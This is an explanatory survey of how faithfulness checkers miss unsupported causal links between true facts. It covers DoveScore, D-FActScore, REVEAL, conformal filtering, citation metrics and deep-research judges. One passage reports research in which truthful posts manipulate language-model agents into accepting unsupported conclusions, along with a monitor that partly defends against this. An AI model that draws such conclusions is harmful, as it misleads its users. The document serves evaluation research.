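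The difficulty of a false account depends on how many pairs of events it puts the wrong way round. For n events,

shuffle degree = inverted pairs / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Five events A, B, C, D and E form ten pairs. The order A, B, D, C, E reverses only C and D, so its shuffle degree is 0.1. This falls in the 0.05 to 0.15 level, which is the hardest because the false account is almost the same as the true one. The other levels are hard (0.30 to 0.40), medium (0.55 to 0.65) and easy (0.80 to 0.90).

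Two people checked 200 of the false accounts. At the hardest level, they found that all the accounts kept the original events intact and 96% changed the meaning. The other 4% presumably swapped events whose order made no difference.

### Why the finer method did worse

Zheng and colleagues report results as the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a checker scores a randomly chosen true account above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A perfect checker gets 100%, and chance is 50%, which is also what a checker gets by giving every account full marks.

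| Checker | Unit it examines | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic claim | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | Sentence | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3 32B | Whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | Claims and their order | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

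FActScore, which checks atomic claims separately, did no better than chance. It scored almost 14 points lower than the whole-text judge, and both used GPT-4o-mini, so the gap comes from the method, not a weaker model. FActScore splits the true and false accounts into roughly the same list of claims, and the source supports every one. The whole-text judge also receives the order of the claims. AlignScore scored between the two, probably because it checks sentences, which can preserve links that atomic claims lose.

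Even so, 64% is a poor result, since the judge would get more than a third of these comparisons wrong. An evaluator should therefore not treat high factual precision as evidence that the story is right, or expect a single reading of the whole text to show whether it is.

### Adding the order of events

DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues propose as a remedy, keeps the splitting but adds a check on order. A model first sorts the claims into event facts, such as "Mike hit Amy", and descriptive facts, such as "Amy is a beautiful girl", whose order does not matter. It then checks each fact against the source. Finally, it lists the supported events twice, once in the order given by the source and once in the order given by the answer. The score is

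DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

E is the share of event facts that are supported, D is the share of descriptive facts that are supported, and α is the share of all facts that are event facts. O is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two lists.

Suppose the answer says that Amy, a beautiful girl, went to the movies with John, that Mike hit her, and that the couple then broke up. It contains three events and one description, all supported, so α = 3/4 and E = D = 1. The trip to the movies should come after the other two events, but the answer puts it first. Two of the three pairs are therefore in the wrong order, so O = 1/3. The score is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.5, whereas FActScore would give 1.

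On average, DoveScore beats FActScore by 14.8 points but beats the whole-text judge by only one, and at the hardest level it falls slightly behind. Its main advantage over the whole-text judge is that it can show which events are out of place.

The formula suggests why small distortions are difficult to detect. A five-event account that swaps two neighbouring events scores 0.9. A true account scores 0.8 if the checker wrongly rejects one of its five events, so one ordinary mistake by the checker is enough to rank the false account higher. The problem is worse for long accounts. Twenty events form 190 pairs, so one swap lowers the score by about half a percentage point, even if it puts an effect before its cause. Reporting the inverted pairs beside the score would be better.

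Order is only one kind of link between events. DoveScore would probably give the library answer a full score despite its unsupported "as a result", because both events have support and their order is reasonable. MontageLie does not test this case directly, because it distorts causes only by rearranging events in time. Its texts are also stories, in which readers rely heavily on order to work out causes, while an explanation of library visits may state its causes and dates outright. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the false accounts and was the best whole-text judge, which may have raised or lowered the scores.

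### Newer models on related tests

The judges in the MontageLie experiments were small or are now old. Research from 2026 on related tasks suggests that newer models still have trouble with relations between true facts, though the size of the problem varies widely.

*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested claims that combine a prominent part the evidence supports with a relation it contradicts. A library version would be "After the bus stop opened, the library extended its hours." The researchers built about 200 such claims each for clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. All eight commercial models rejected these claims less often than ordinary false ones on all three kinds of evidence. On clinical trials, GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell from 94.1% to 88.7%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's fell from 86.6% to 73.9%. On charts, Gemini's fell from 87.3% to 60.6%.

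The models seemed to have more difficulty combining the facts than finding them. Their performance did not consistently improve when Liu and colleagues gave them the relevant facts as separate statements, but it improved when the researchers also stated how the facts combined. Stricter instructions made Gemini reject more of the bad claims, but also more of the sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked robust by comparison, falling from 91.6% to 86.2% on clinical trials, but it also rejected about a quarter of the true claims there. Evaluators who test a judge on bad links therefore also need to test it on sound ones.

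Models can also supply a link that no source states. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models truthful posts about news events that together suggested an unsupported conclusion. Twelve of the models accepted such conclusions more than 65% of the time. In one case, a count of 13 people appeared near reports of a hostage-taking, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages. A majority vote among five runs left acceptance at 60% to 75%, depending on the group of models, and having another model review the evidence left it at 58% to 70%, so agreement between runs or models that make the same inference does not show that the inference is supported.

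Hu and colleagues had more success with a monitor that first checks whether any single post directly establishes the conclusion. Telling the models the result of this check made their decisions 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate. But the monitor does not combine posts, so it can also flag a conclusion that validly follows from two of them together.

A judge may also recognise a problem but not act on it. In *MisleadQA* (2026), a dataset that pairs questions with true statements outside their scope, models chose the wrong answers these statements suggested even when they separately judged the statements to be out of scope. Adding the correct context nearly removed the effect. For the library answer, this suggests asking the judge about the causal link separately, using its answer in the final verdict, and showing it the sentence about the bus stop.

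### Facts about different people with the same name

An account can also be false because its facts belong to different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a Llama model's biography of Dick Hanley, which combines the birth year of a swimmer of that name (1936) with the death year of an American football figure (1970). Wikipedia supports every claim, so the biography has a FActScore of 100%, but no such Dick Hanley existed. The text implies that the two men are one person simply by using one name throughout.

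To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 subjects. They gave models search results for each name, often covering several people, and asked for a biography. They then scored the results with a modified measure, D-FActScore:

1. Split the biography into atomic claims.
2. Group the claims that a reader with no outside knowledge would take to be about the same person.
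3. Find the Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
4. Check every claim in the group against that page alone.

The formula is otherwise the same as FActScore's. A biography that keeps two namesakes clearly apart loses nothing, because its claims form two groups.

Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models. ChatGPT's score fell from 98.3% under FActScore to 92.1% under D-FActScore, Tulu's from 91.9% to 83.2%, and Llama's from 94.8% to 78.4%, which moved Llama from second place to third. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the search results, which raises FActScore, while Tulu was better at telling the people apart.

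An automatic version ranked the three models as the annotators did but caught less of the problem, scoring Llama at 86.4% instead of 78.4%. The models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the flaw in the scoring does not depend on the model. An evaluator should settle whom or what a group of claims is about before looking for evidence, and then reject evidence about anyone or anything else. The same precaution would stop an answer from combining one library's longer hours with the visitor figures of another library of the same name.

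D-FActScore does not cover other false links. Chiang and Lee themselves give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true and neither is attributed to the wrong subject, so only a check of the "because" would catch the error.

### Copied sentences that point to the wrong context

A summary can copy sentences word for word and still be unfaithful, because a phrase such as "that's why" depends on what comes before it. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) gives an example from a news article about Mount Everest. The article reports that most climbers fail to reach the summit and that they leave thousands of pounds of trash. It then introduces an Indian army team's planned clean-up with "that's why". A summary copied the sentences about the failed climbs and the clean-up but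 left out the trash, so it implies that the army is cleaning up because climbers fail to reach the summit.

The researchers examined 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, produced by 16 extractive systems, which select passages instead of writing new text. They found at least one of five problems in 30.3% of the summaries. The most common was a pronoun or similar expression with no clear referent (15.4%), followed by a connective or fragment without its necessary context (10.7%). Most of the problems were not false links, and only 1.1% of summaries had what the researchers call "incorrect discourse", where a sentence or fragment connects to the wrong context.

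That 1.1% probably understates how common false links are. The Everest error involves a false cause, but the researchers count it as incorrect coreference because "that" refers to the wrong thing. Incorrect coreference appears in another 3.9% of summaries, though not every such error creates a false link. The researchers also left out relations implied without a linking word, which they considered rare in their data and hard to annotate consistently.

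Existing automatic measures mostly missed these errors, because a checker that compares each summary sentence with the article finds a perfect match when the sentence was copied. Zhang and colleagues therefore built ExtEval, whose checks include whether a pronoun refers to the same thing in the summary as in the article, and whether a sentence with a connective is missing the neighbouring sentence it depends on. ExtEval's overall score correlated with human judgments at 0.54, compared with 0.37 for the best existing measure. But its test for connectives was much better at finding missing context (0.61) than wrong connections (0.20), and it cannot distinguish between them.

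Chatbots usually write their own sentences, so the rates may not apply to them, but the same error could occur whenever an answer quotes search results. When a copied sentence contains "that's why", "but" or "as a result", an evaluator should check whether the text before it in the answer matches the text before it in the source. If it doesn't, the evaluator should write out the link that the answer now implies and check that claim.

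### Using discourse structure to check long summaries

*Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) uses Rhetorical Structure Theory to study where bad links occur in long summaries. The theory represents a text as a tree whose leaves are clauses or similar units, and labels such as "elaboration" or "contrast" describe how the branches relate. Zhong and Litman parsed summaries of scientific papers and government reports and compared the trees with error labels on 3,138 sentences.

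They conclude that errors are more common in sentences made of several units. Their breakdown by error type gives less reason to expect this pattern for discourse link errors. Of the sentences with a link error, 23% consisted of a single unit, the same share as for error-free sentences. However, the parser had divided 14% of sentences with link errors between two branches of the tree, compared with 8% of error-free sentences. Sentences divided this way may be closely connected to the sentences around them.

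Their method, StructScore, adjusts the scores that an existing checker gives to each sentence. If s is a sentence's score between 0 and 1, x is a measure of its prominence in the tree, and m is the average of x over the summary, the first adjustment is

f(s) = s^(1 + m − x)

Less prominent sentences had more errors, so the formula lowers their scores. A sentence with s = 0.8 and a prominence 0.3 below average drops to about 0.75. A second adjustment accounts for the sentence's complexity. StructScore also divides the source along the main branches of its tree instead of into fixed-length blocks, so related passages are more likely to stay together.

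With a checker called MiniCheck, the full method raised the area under the ROC curve from 78.7% to 86.3% on summaries of scientific papers and from 83.2% to 88.1% on government reports. But on summaries that combined several news articles, the area fell from 57.7% to 38.5%, worse than chance. Dividing the source differently, without adjusting the scores, gave a slightly better average across the benchmark's five kinds of document.

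None of this tests whether a particular link has support. Zhong and Litman use the shape of the discourse tree but not its relation labels. For now, an evaluator can use discourse structure to keep related parts of the source together, but still has to check each "because" against them. An evaluator could use the structure more directly by finding each causal relation in the summary and looking for the same relation between the same two events in the source.

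## Checking whether each step follows from what came before

The model has often inferred a link that the source doesn't state. A checker then has to ask whether the link follows from claims that do have support.

### The procedure

1. Write the link as a full claim, and list its premises, the statements it rests on.
2. Add only the background knowledge that the rules of the check permit, such as arithmetic and the meanings of words, and write down each addition.
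3. Assume that every premise is true, and look for a counterexample, meaning a situation in which the premises hold but the link is false.
4. If a counterexample exists, name the missing premise that would rule it out, and look for evidence of that premise.

In the library answer, the premises are the extension of hours and the rise in visits. A generous checker might also allow the general knowledge that longer hours tend to attract visitors, but the earlier counterexample, in which the new visitors all came by bus, still applies. The missing premise is that nothing else explains the rise. The source gives no evidence for this, so the link fails the check, but the checker now knows to look for evidence such as visitor counts by hour.

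The missing premise must not merely restate the link. "If a library extends its hours and visits rise, the hours caused the rise" would make the step follow, but anyone who doubted the link would doubt this premise too.

Researchers have automated parts of the procedure. *SymDiag* (2026) describes a system that translates each step into formal logic and tests whether the step could be false while the earlier premises are true. If so, the system can produce a counterexample. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a system that searches for missing premises. When a step neither follows from the earlier statements nor contradicts them, a language model proposes premises from the context or from common sense, and the system keeps those consistent with what it has already established.

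Consistency with the source is too weak a requirement for causal links. The premise "Nothing else explains the rise" is consistent with the library source, which never states that the bus stop brought anyone in. Checking only for consistency would therefore accept this premise without the evidence it needs.

### Entailment trees and REVEAL

Much of this work goes back to entailment trees, which Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*. A tree has known facts at its leaves, intermediate conclusions above them and the answer at its root. For example, one step concludes that light bounces off a mirror from the facts that light bounces off reflective objects and that a mirror is a reflective object. Three annotators wrote trees for 1,840 school science questions, with a total of 5,881 steps. They aimed to include everything a young child would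 need to know, which makes hidden premises explicit. But they accepted any step that "a person would typically infer", and that standard can let through an unsupported claim, such as that the longer hours brought in the library's visitors, because many people would infer it.

A step can fail because its facts lack evidence or because its conclusion does not follow, and a single label would not show which problem occurred. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces REVEAL, a dataset that labels the two separately in chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes to reach an answer. Annotators first mark whether a step introduces outside facts, draws an inference from earlier steps, or does both. They then compare the facts with up to three Wikipedia passages and judge the inference as if all the facts were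 right. For example, one answer gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The Texas figure is wrong, but the inference counts as correct because the conclusion follows from the figures given.

The main part of REVEAL has 1,002 answers from three models, with 3,360 steps. In 77.3% of the answers, at least one step lacked full support from the passages, while only 18.5% had a step that did not follow. Some of this gap comes from the search for evidence, since 21 of the 40 unsupported steps that Jacovi and colleagues examined were true. The 18.5% is also a poor guide to how often models assert bad causal links, because the answers are short solutions to quiz and estimation questions, where most inferences combine two facts. If an answer states a cause as plain fact, annotators may well classify it as a fact to look up.

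Annotators found both judgments difficult. Even after Jacovi and colleagues had run three pilot rounds, agreement was 0.49 for evidence and 0.46 for logic, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They put another 224 answers, 18% of the total, into a separate set because each had at least one step for which no three of the five annotators chose the same label.

The automatic checkers were less accurate at judging logic than evidence. A classifier trained to recognise entailment was the best at deciding whether a passage supported a step, with an average F1 score of 88.4%, but the worst at deciding whether a step followed from earlier ones, with 47.3%. The prompted language models tended to label inferences correct. A tool that matches claims to sources well may therefore be poor at judging whether a claim introduced by "as a result" follows from the previous one. PaLM 2's score for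 judging whole answers rose from 61.9% to 76.4% when Jacovi and colleagues combined its verdicts on individual steps instead of asking for one overall verdict.

Those models date from 2023 or earlier, but newer ones still make mistakes on this kind of task. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label 2,044 steps in which models reasoned from a supplied text. Of the answers with at least one faulty step, 49.5% still reached the right conclusion, so a correct answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning. In questions from law, business and civil service exams, 34.4% of the faulty steps were "overreaching claims", conclusions stronger than the premises allow. The best checker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 81.5% for telling faulty steps from sound ones. Pham and colleagues chose answers on which automatic judges disagreed, so ordinary answers should be easier to check. They also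 found that a list of error types helps, raising the score of one open model, Gemma 4 31B, from 68.8% to 77.5%.

### Checking each step against its own premises

A late step in a chain of reasoning usually depends on only a few of the earlier ones. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) link each step to the smallest set of earlier steps sufficient to verify it. They call the result a Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chain, or PARC. A language model finds each step's premises, then checks the step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against those premises alone. An algorithm then follows the links and marks any valid step that depends on a faulty one as an "accumulation error".

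To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues collected correct and incorrect solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets and planted errors in some of the correct ones. OpenAI's o1-preview model supplied the reference labels. The researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with four of the premise labels and five of the error labels.

GPT-4o found about 90% or more of the premises in each dataset. Its accuracy in classifying steps rose by 4 to 11 percentage points when it was given only the premises instead of the whole chain. The biggest gain was on accumulation errors. In incorrect solutions to school-level problems, GPT-4o recognised 13% of these errors with the full chain and 45% with the premises alone. Using only the premises also led models to misclassify more sound steps as errors. In correct solutions to competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96% to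 78%.

Planted errors were easier to catch than natural ones. On the school-level problems, GPT-4o classified 87% of steps correctly in solutions with planted errors but only 65% in solutions that were wrong to begin with. A checker may likewise do worse on unsupported links that a chatbot wrote itself than on planted ones.

Using PARC on causal claims is risky because it hides the rest of the chain from the judge. This is safe in mathematics, where a conclusion that follows from two premises still follows when someone adds a third, but a likely cause can become doubtful when new information arrives. If a judge of the library link sees only the longer hours and the rise in visits, it has no information about the bus stop. An evaluator should therefore show the judge the source along with the link's premises, and ask specifically about other possible causes.

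### Coherent factuality

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) uses links between claims to remove doubtful parts of an answer, with a statistical guarantee about what remains. It builds on a method by Mohri and Hashimoto that scores each claim separately and deletes those with low confidence. In one solution about an investment, that earlier method deleted the formula for compound interest but kept the line that substitutes numbers into "the formula". Each remaining line was correct, but a reader could no longer follow the argument.

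Rubin-Toles and colleagues apply their stricter standard to an ordered list of claims. The list is coherently factual if every claim is deducible from the claims before it, the question and an accepted body of knowledge. They leave "deducible" undefined because a schoolchild may need a proof of a step that is obvious to a mathematician.

They represent an answer as a deducibility graph, with arrows from each claim to the claims that rely on it. A claim's ancestors are all the claims it relies on, directly or indirectly. If the filter removes a claim, it must also remove every claim with that ancestor, since those claims have lost part of their justification.

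Here is a graph for a longer version of the library answer. The risk scores are invented.

| Claim | Relies on | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A. The library extended its hours in January 2023. | Source | 0 |
| B. Visits rose 18% that year. | Source | 0 |
| C. The longer hours caused the rise. | A and B | 0.6 |
| D. Returning to the old hours would lose those visitors. | C | 0.2 |
| E. The library had more visits in 2023 than in 2022. | B | 0.2 |

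The causal link has to be a claim in the graph, because an arrow from A to C means only that C relies on A.

The researchers score the claims by asking the model for five alternative answers to the same question and counting how often each claim recurs. Claims that recur less often have a higher risk. If the filter kept every claim with a risk of 0.2 or less and treated each one separately, A, B, D and E would survive, leaving a warning about lost visitors with no reason behind it. The graph filter also removes D, because its ancestor C was removed, and returns A, B and E. If the cut-off rises to 0.6, the filter returns all five claims, including C, the unsupported link.

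#### Setting the threshold

The choice of cut-off uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from past cases with known outcomes. It works as follows:

1. Collect n calibration answers, and have people judge the versions of each that the filter produces at different cut-offs.
2. For each answer, record its failure point, the lowest cut-off at which the filtered version is no longer coherently factual. For the library answer this is 0.6.
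3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, and rank the failure points from lowest to highest.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest failure point, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.
5. For a new answer, use the highest available cut-off that is strictly below the threshold.

With 50 calibration answers and an acceptable error rate of 10%, α(n + 1) is 5.1, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest failure point. If that threshold is 0.4, the returned library answer consists of A, B and E.

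The guarantee depends on an argument about ranks. If the new answer comes from the same process as the 50 calibration answers, its failure point is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The filtered answer can be wrong only if its failure point is among the five lowest, which has a probability of 5/51, or about 9.8%. The filtered answer is therefore coherently factual with at least 90% probability. This holds even if the graphs are poor, provided that people judge the filtered answers themselves.

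The 90% guarantee is an average over answers, so the error rate could be much higher on one type of question. It also depends on the annotators' idea of what follows from what, and it doesn't hold if the new questions differ from the calibration questions, for example if the threshold was set on algebra and the new questions are about libraries. The guarantee doesn't require the answer to be useful, since an empty answer contains no errors.

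That last point matters for plausible links because a model may repeat them every time. If all five alternative answers also credit the longer hours, claim C has a risk of 0 and looks as safe as the facts. If this happens in five of the 50 calibration answers, the threshold falls to 0 and the filter returns nothing for any question, which would still satisfy the guarantee but make the method useless.

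A variant called descendant weighting could make this worse. It averages a claim's own risk with the median risk of the claims that depend on it. In the library graph, C's risk would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 because the model is confident about D, even though D's only support is C.

#### Results and the quality of the graphs

On competition mathematics, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% while keeping nearly 90% of them. Mohri and Hashimoto's older method missed its targets under this stricter standard. The newer method's filtered answers were also easier to check. When GPT-4o checked them for errors, it raised a false alarm in 17% of cases, compared with 32% for answers filtered by the older method.

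Language models generated the graphs, and the quality varied. Ten graphs by GPT-4o needed an average of 1.8 edits to match ideal graphs drawn by hand, and all ten met the formal requirements. Ten graphs by Llama 3.1 70B needed an average of 10.7 edits, and only 40% met the requirements. But GPT-4o struggled with long answers.

The method did not work for biographies. Rubin-Toles and colleagues found the graphs for these "nonsensical", with cycles in which claims relied on themselves. They attribute this to biographies' lack of directed structure, since a birthplace does not follow from a career. A chatbot's explanation usually falls between a biography and a proof, because most of its facts stand alone and a few linking claims depend on them. For such answers, it seems safer to draw arrows only into the linking claims and the conclusions that depend on them.

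### Learning to find missing steps

*Mind the Gap* (2025) presents CoT-Bridge, a model that finds skipped steps in mathematical solutions and writes them in. In one example, the problem is to find how many throws of two eight-sided dice guarantee a repeated total. A solution that notes the totals run from 2 to 16 and then answers "16 throws" skips the step of explaining that there are 15 possible totals, so 16 throws must include a repeat.

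The researchers created such gaps for their training data by deleting steps from complete solutions with at least six steps. They deleted one or two steps, or up to three if the solution had more than ten. They always kept the final step, and they left about a fifth of the solutions whole so that the model would also learn to recognize when nothing is missing. CoT-Bridge learned from 588,000 examples to predict where steps had been deleted and what they contained.

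On the test set, 78.0% of the gaps CoT-Bridge reported were real, and it found 78.4% of the real gaps. A general model about ten times larger, without this training, scored about 34% on both measures. The researchers then used CoT-Bridge to fill gaps in existing training data. A Llama model trained on the filled-in version of one dataset averaged 49.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for the original. In a comparable test with another model, CoT-Bridge's additions raised scores by 3.4 percentage points, while inserting steps at random places raised them by 0.6.

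CoT-Bridge also brought smaller gains on logic puzzles, and *Mind the Gap* suggests extending it to law, medicine and science. But there is reason to expect trouble with empirical claims. Someone created every gap in the training data by removing a step, so a valid step always exists to fill it. No one removed a step between longer hours and more visits, so a valid one may not exist. A model trained always to fill gaps might write "Most of the new visitors came in the evening," which would make the answer read better but would be made up. Even in mathematics, the researchers do not guarantee that the inserted steps are correct.

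To handle empirical text, a model that finds gaps in reasoning would need training examples in which the right response is that the evidence cannot fill the gap. It could then phrase the missing premise as a question, such as "Did the new visitors come during the added hours?", for a search to try to answer.

### Explanations that are not deductive

Ordinary explanations are rarely deductive. A doctor who blames a rash on a new drug, or a historian who blames a riot on the price of bread, chooses the best explanation of the facts and accepts that another is possible. In nearly every such inference, the premises could be true and the conclusion false, so a checker that requires each step to follow deductively would reject good explanations along with bad ones.

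One approach is to grade how well a step is supported instead of giving a yes or no verdict. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how reliably each claim follows from the claims before it, and distinguishes claims that do not follow from claims that are false. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) have human annotators rate three criteria from 1 to 5, guided by more than 30 written conditions. The criteria come from informal logic, the study of everyday argument: whether each premise is relevant, whether it is acceptable, and whether the premises together are sufficient for the conclusion.

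One of their examples closely resembles the library answer. Its conclusion is that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The premises are that the canyon's landscape has changed by becoming wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the canyon is a landscape. All three are true, but the argument scores only 2 out of 5 for sufficiency, partly because no premise connects erosion to this particular widening. Only 27% of the roughly 1,000 arguments that GPT-4 and ChatGPT generated scored 4 or 5.

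Grading also seems to make annotators more consistent. Weir and colleagues report agreement of 0.53, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 and 0.31 for two earlier datasets that used yes-or-no labels. However, the annotators were four of the paper's authors, who had developed the conditions together, so the rating scale may not explain all of the difference. Someone also still has to choose the lowest acceptable grade. Weir and colleagues chose 4 and accept that the right standard depends on the subject.

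The deductive test is useful even when no explanation could pass it, because it identifies the premise that needs grading. In the library example, that premise is that nothing else explains the rise in visits. Based on the original source, it would get a 1 or a 2, since the source mentions another possible cause. If a survey showed that all the extra visits fell in the new evening hours, a 4 would be reasonable. The link still wouldn't be deductively certain, since a popular new evening bus could also have brought those visitors, but most councils would accept it as a reason to keep the evening staff.

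## Checking citations for support and for real use

Chatbots that search the web usually cite their sources, so a reader who doubts a bridging claim can open the cited page and check whether it supports the claim. Even if it does, the citation is unfaithful if the model didn't rely on the page when it wrote the claim. Most evaluations measure only support.

### Attribution, recall and precision

The usual standard for support is "attributable to identified sources", which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2023). An annotator first checks that a statement is understandable, then asks whether a generic hearer would agree with the sentence "According to this source, [statement]". Ding and colleagues' complaint that the "generic hearer" is unspecified applies here, but the library link correctly fails this standard.

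Evaluators usually measure citation support with two rates. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang used human raters to measure both for four early AI search engines. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Those systems are no longer current, but later benchmarks kept the measures.

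ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates them with a classifier that judges entailment:

- For recall, a statement scores 1 if its cited passages, joined into one text, entail it, and 0 if they do not.
- For precision, a citation scores 0 if its statement has a recall of 0. It also scores 0 if the passage cannot support the statement alone and the other citations support it just as well without that passage. Otherwise it scores 1.

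If a sentence needs passages A and B and cites both, each citation scores 1. Also citing an irrelevant passage C leaves recall at 1 but lowers precision to two thirds.

### How a joined sentence defeats these measures

Suppose a library notice (A) gives the new hours and council statistics (B) give the rise in visits. The table below shows how a careful judge would treat three sentences that each cite both sources.

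| Sentence | Each source alone | Each alone, with a "partial" label | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The library extended its hours in January 2023, and visits rose 18% that year." | A no, B no | A partial, B partial | Yes |
| "The library extended its hours in January 2023 and, as a result, visits rose 18%." | A no, B no | A partial, B partial | No |
| "The library extended its hours in January 2023, and a survey found residents delighted." | A no, B no | A partial, B no | No |

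A checker that judges each source alone rejects the sound sentence along with the bad ones. If it judges the sources together, it accepts the sound sentence but gives the unsupported link and the invented survey the same verdict. Using a "partial" label distinguishes the invented survey from the unsupported link, but not the link from the sound sentence.

If the last two columns show that each source gives partial support but the two together still fall short, the link may be unsupported. But a third, invented detail in the sentence would produce the same pattern, so it is safer to extract the link as a separate item, as recommended earlier, and judge it against all the cited sources together.

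Under ALCE's rules, the library link has a recall of 0, so both citations get a precision of 0, even though A and B are the right sources for the two facts. Two irrelevant pages would get the same scores. These scores assume that the classifier detects the missing cause, which is doubtful given how poorly the entailment classifier in Jacovi and colleagues' tests performed on inferences. If the classifier labels the sentence as supported, recall and precision are both perfect.

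The position of the citations matters too. If the chatbot cites A after "January 2023" and B after "18%", an evaluator may check each half against its own source, pass both, and never check "as a result". *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar gap. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents that a search has found.) A model was asked how long a character named Gabby spends in a coma in *The Choice*. It attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice" and none to "three months". That answer could have perfect citation precision, although the only part the user asked about has no source.

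### Instructions to the judges of research reports

Deep research agents search the web over many steps and write long, cited reports, so they constantly connect facts from different sources. Recent benchmarks use language models to judge these reports, but differ in how they instruct the judges to handle these connections.

The simplest approach is to judge each source alone. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to judge, yes or no, whether each listed source supports each statement. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source was judged to support the cited statement. A statement counts as unsupported if no single source was judged to support it. A statement that combines two sources can therefore count as unsupported whether it combines them correctly or badly.

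In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) also score each claim against one cited source at a time, but with three possible scores: 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. The sound library sentence and the unsupported link would probably each get two zeros.

Writers rarely repeat a citation in every sentence, which makes some claims harder to check. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cited sentence about solar cells reaching 45% efficiency, followed by an uncited one: "This dramatic increase is due to the layering of different semiconductor materials." Their method traces the second sentence back to the first and checks it against the same source. In the reports they examined, 62.5% of the checkable claims had their own citation, and they estimate that tracing raises the share a judge can check to about 91%.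 Tracing should help with links in particular, since a sentence beginning "This is due to" often follows the cited fact it explains.

A judge must still decide whether the source in the inherited citation supports the claim. For human annotators, Han and colleagues require the source to contain the claim's core facts, including causality, "clearly and directly". Their automatic judge uses a looser rule. It checks one web page at a time and may accept a claim that the page "clearly implies", although it is also instructed to be extremely strict.

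Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, come closest to the check a bridging claim needs. They tell the judge, "Joint evidence may support a claim, but do not infer missing premises," and require a verdict of "partial" if a source supports only one component of a claim. A judge who followed these rules would accept the sound library sentence and mark the link as "partial", because neither source rules out other causes.

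The same instructions tell the judge to give two verdicts on a claim, one based on the pages the report cited and one based on all the evidence found. The judge may not count a new page toward the first verdict. If a later survey of evening visits supported the library link, for example, the link could pass as a fact while its citation still failed.

### Figures for deep research agents

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine systems and reported results as of August 2025. GPT-5's deep research mode did best by a wide margin, with 12.5% of its relevant statements unsupported by any listed source and 79.1% of its citations accurate. The unsupported share was 53.6% for Gemini, 74.6% for YouChat, 90.2% for Copilot's Think Deeper mode and 97.5% for Perplexity. Citation accuracy for these four ranged from 50.3% to 72.3% in the results table, though the paper's text gives 40.3%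 for Gemini.

Because the judge considered each source alone, the highest of these rates include statements that correctly combine several sources, not only invented facts. The researchers left out the cited pages that were inaccessible, about 15% of the total, so a true statement that depended on one of those pages could also count as unsupported. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels on 100 checks.

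Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Its answers averaged about six citations, 58% of them accurate, yet they contained almost no supported statements. Both figures can be right only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

Fan and colleagues scored 100 reports from each of four systems. They give the share of claim-source pairs with full support (f) and the average score. The average score is f − n, where n is the share with no support, so both n and the share with partial support, 1 − f − n, can be calculated from those two figures.

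| System | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% |

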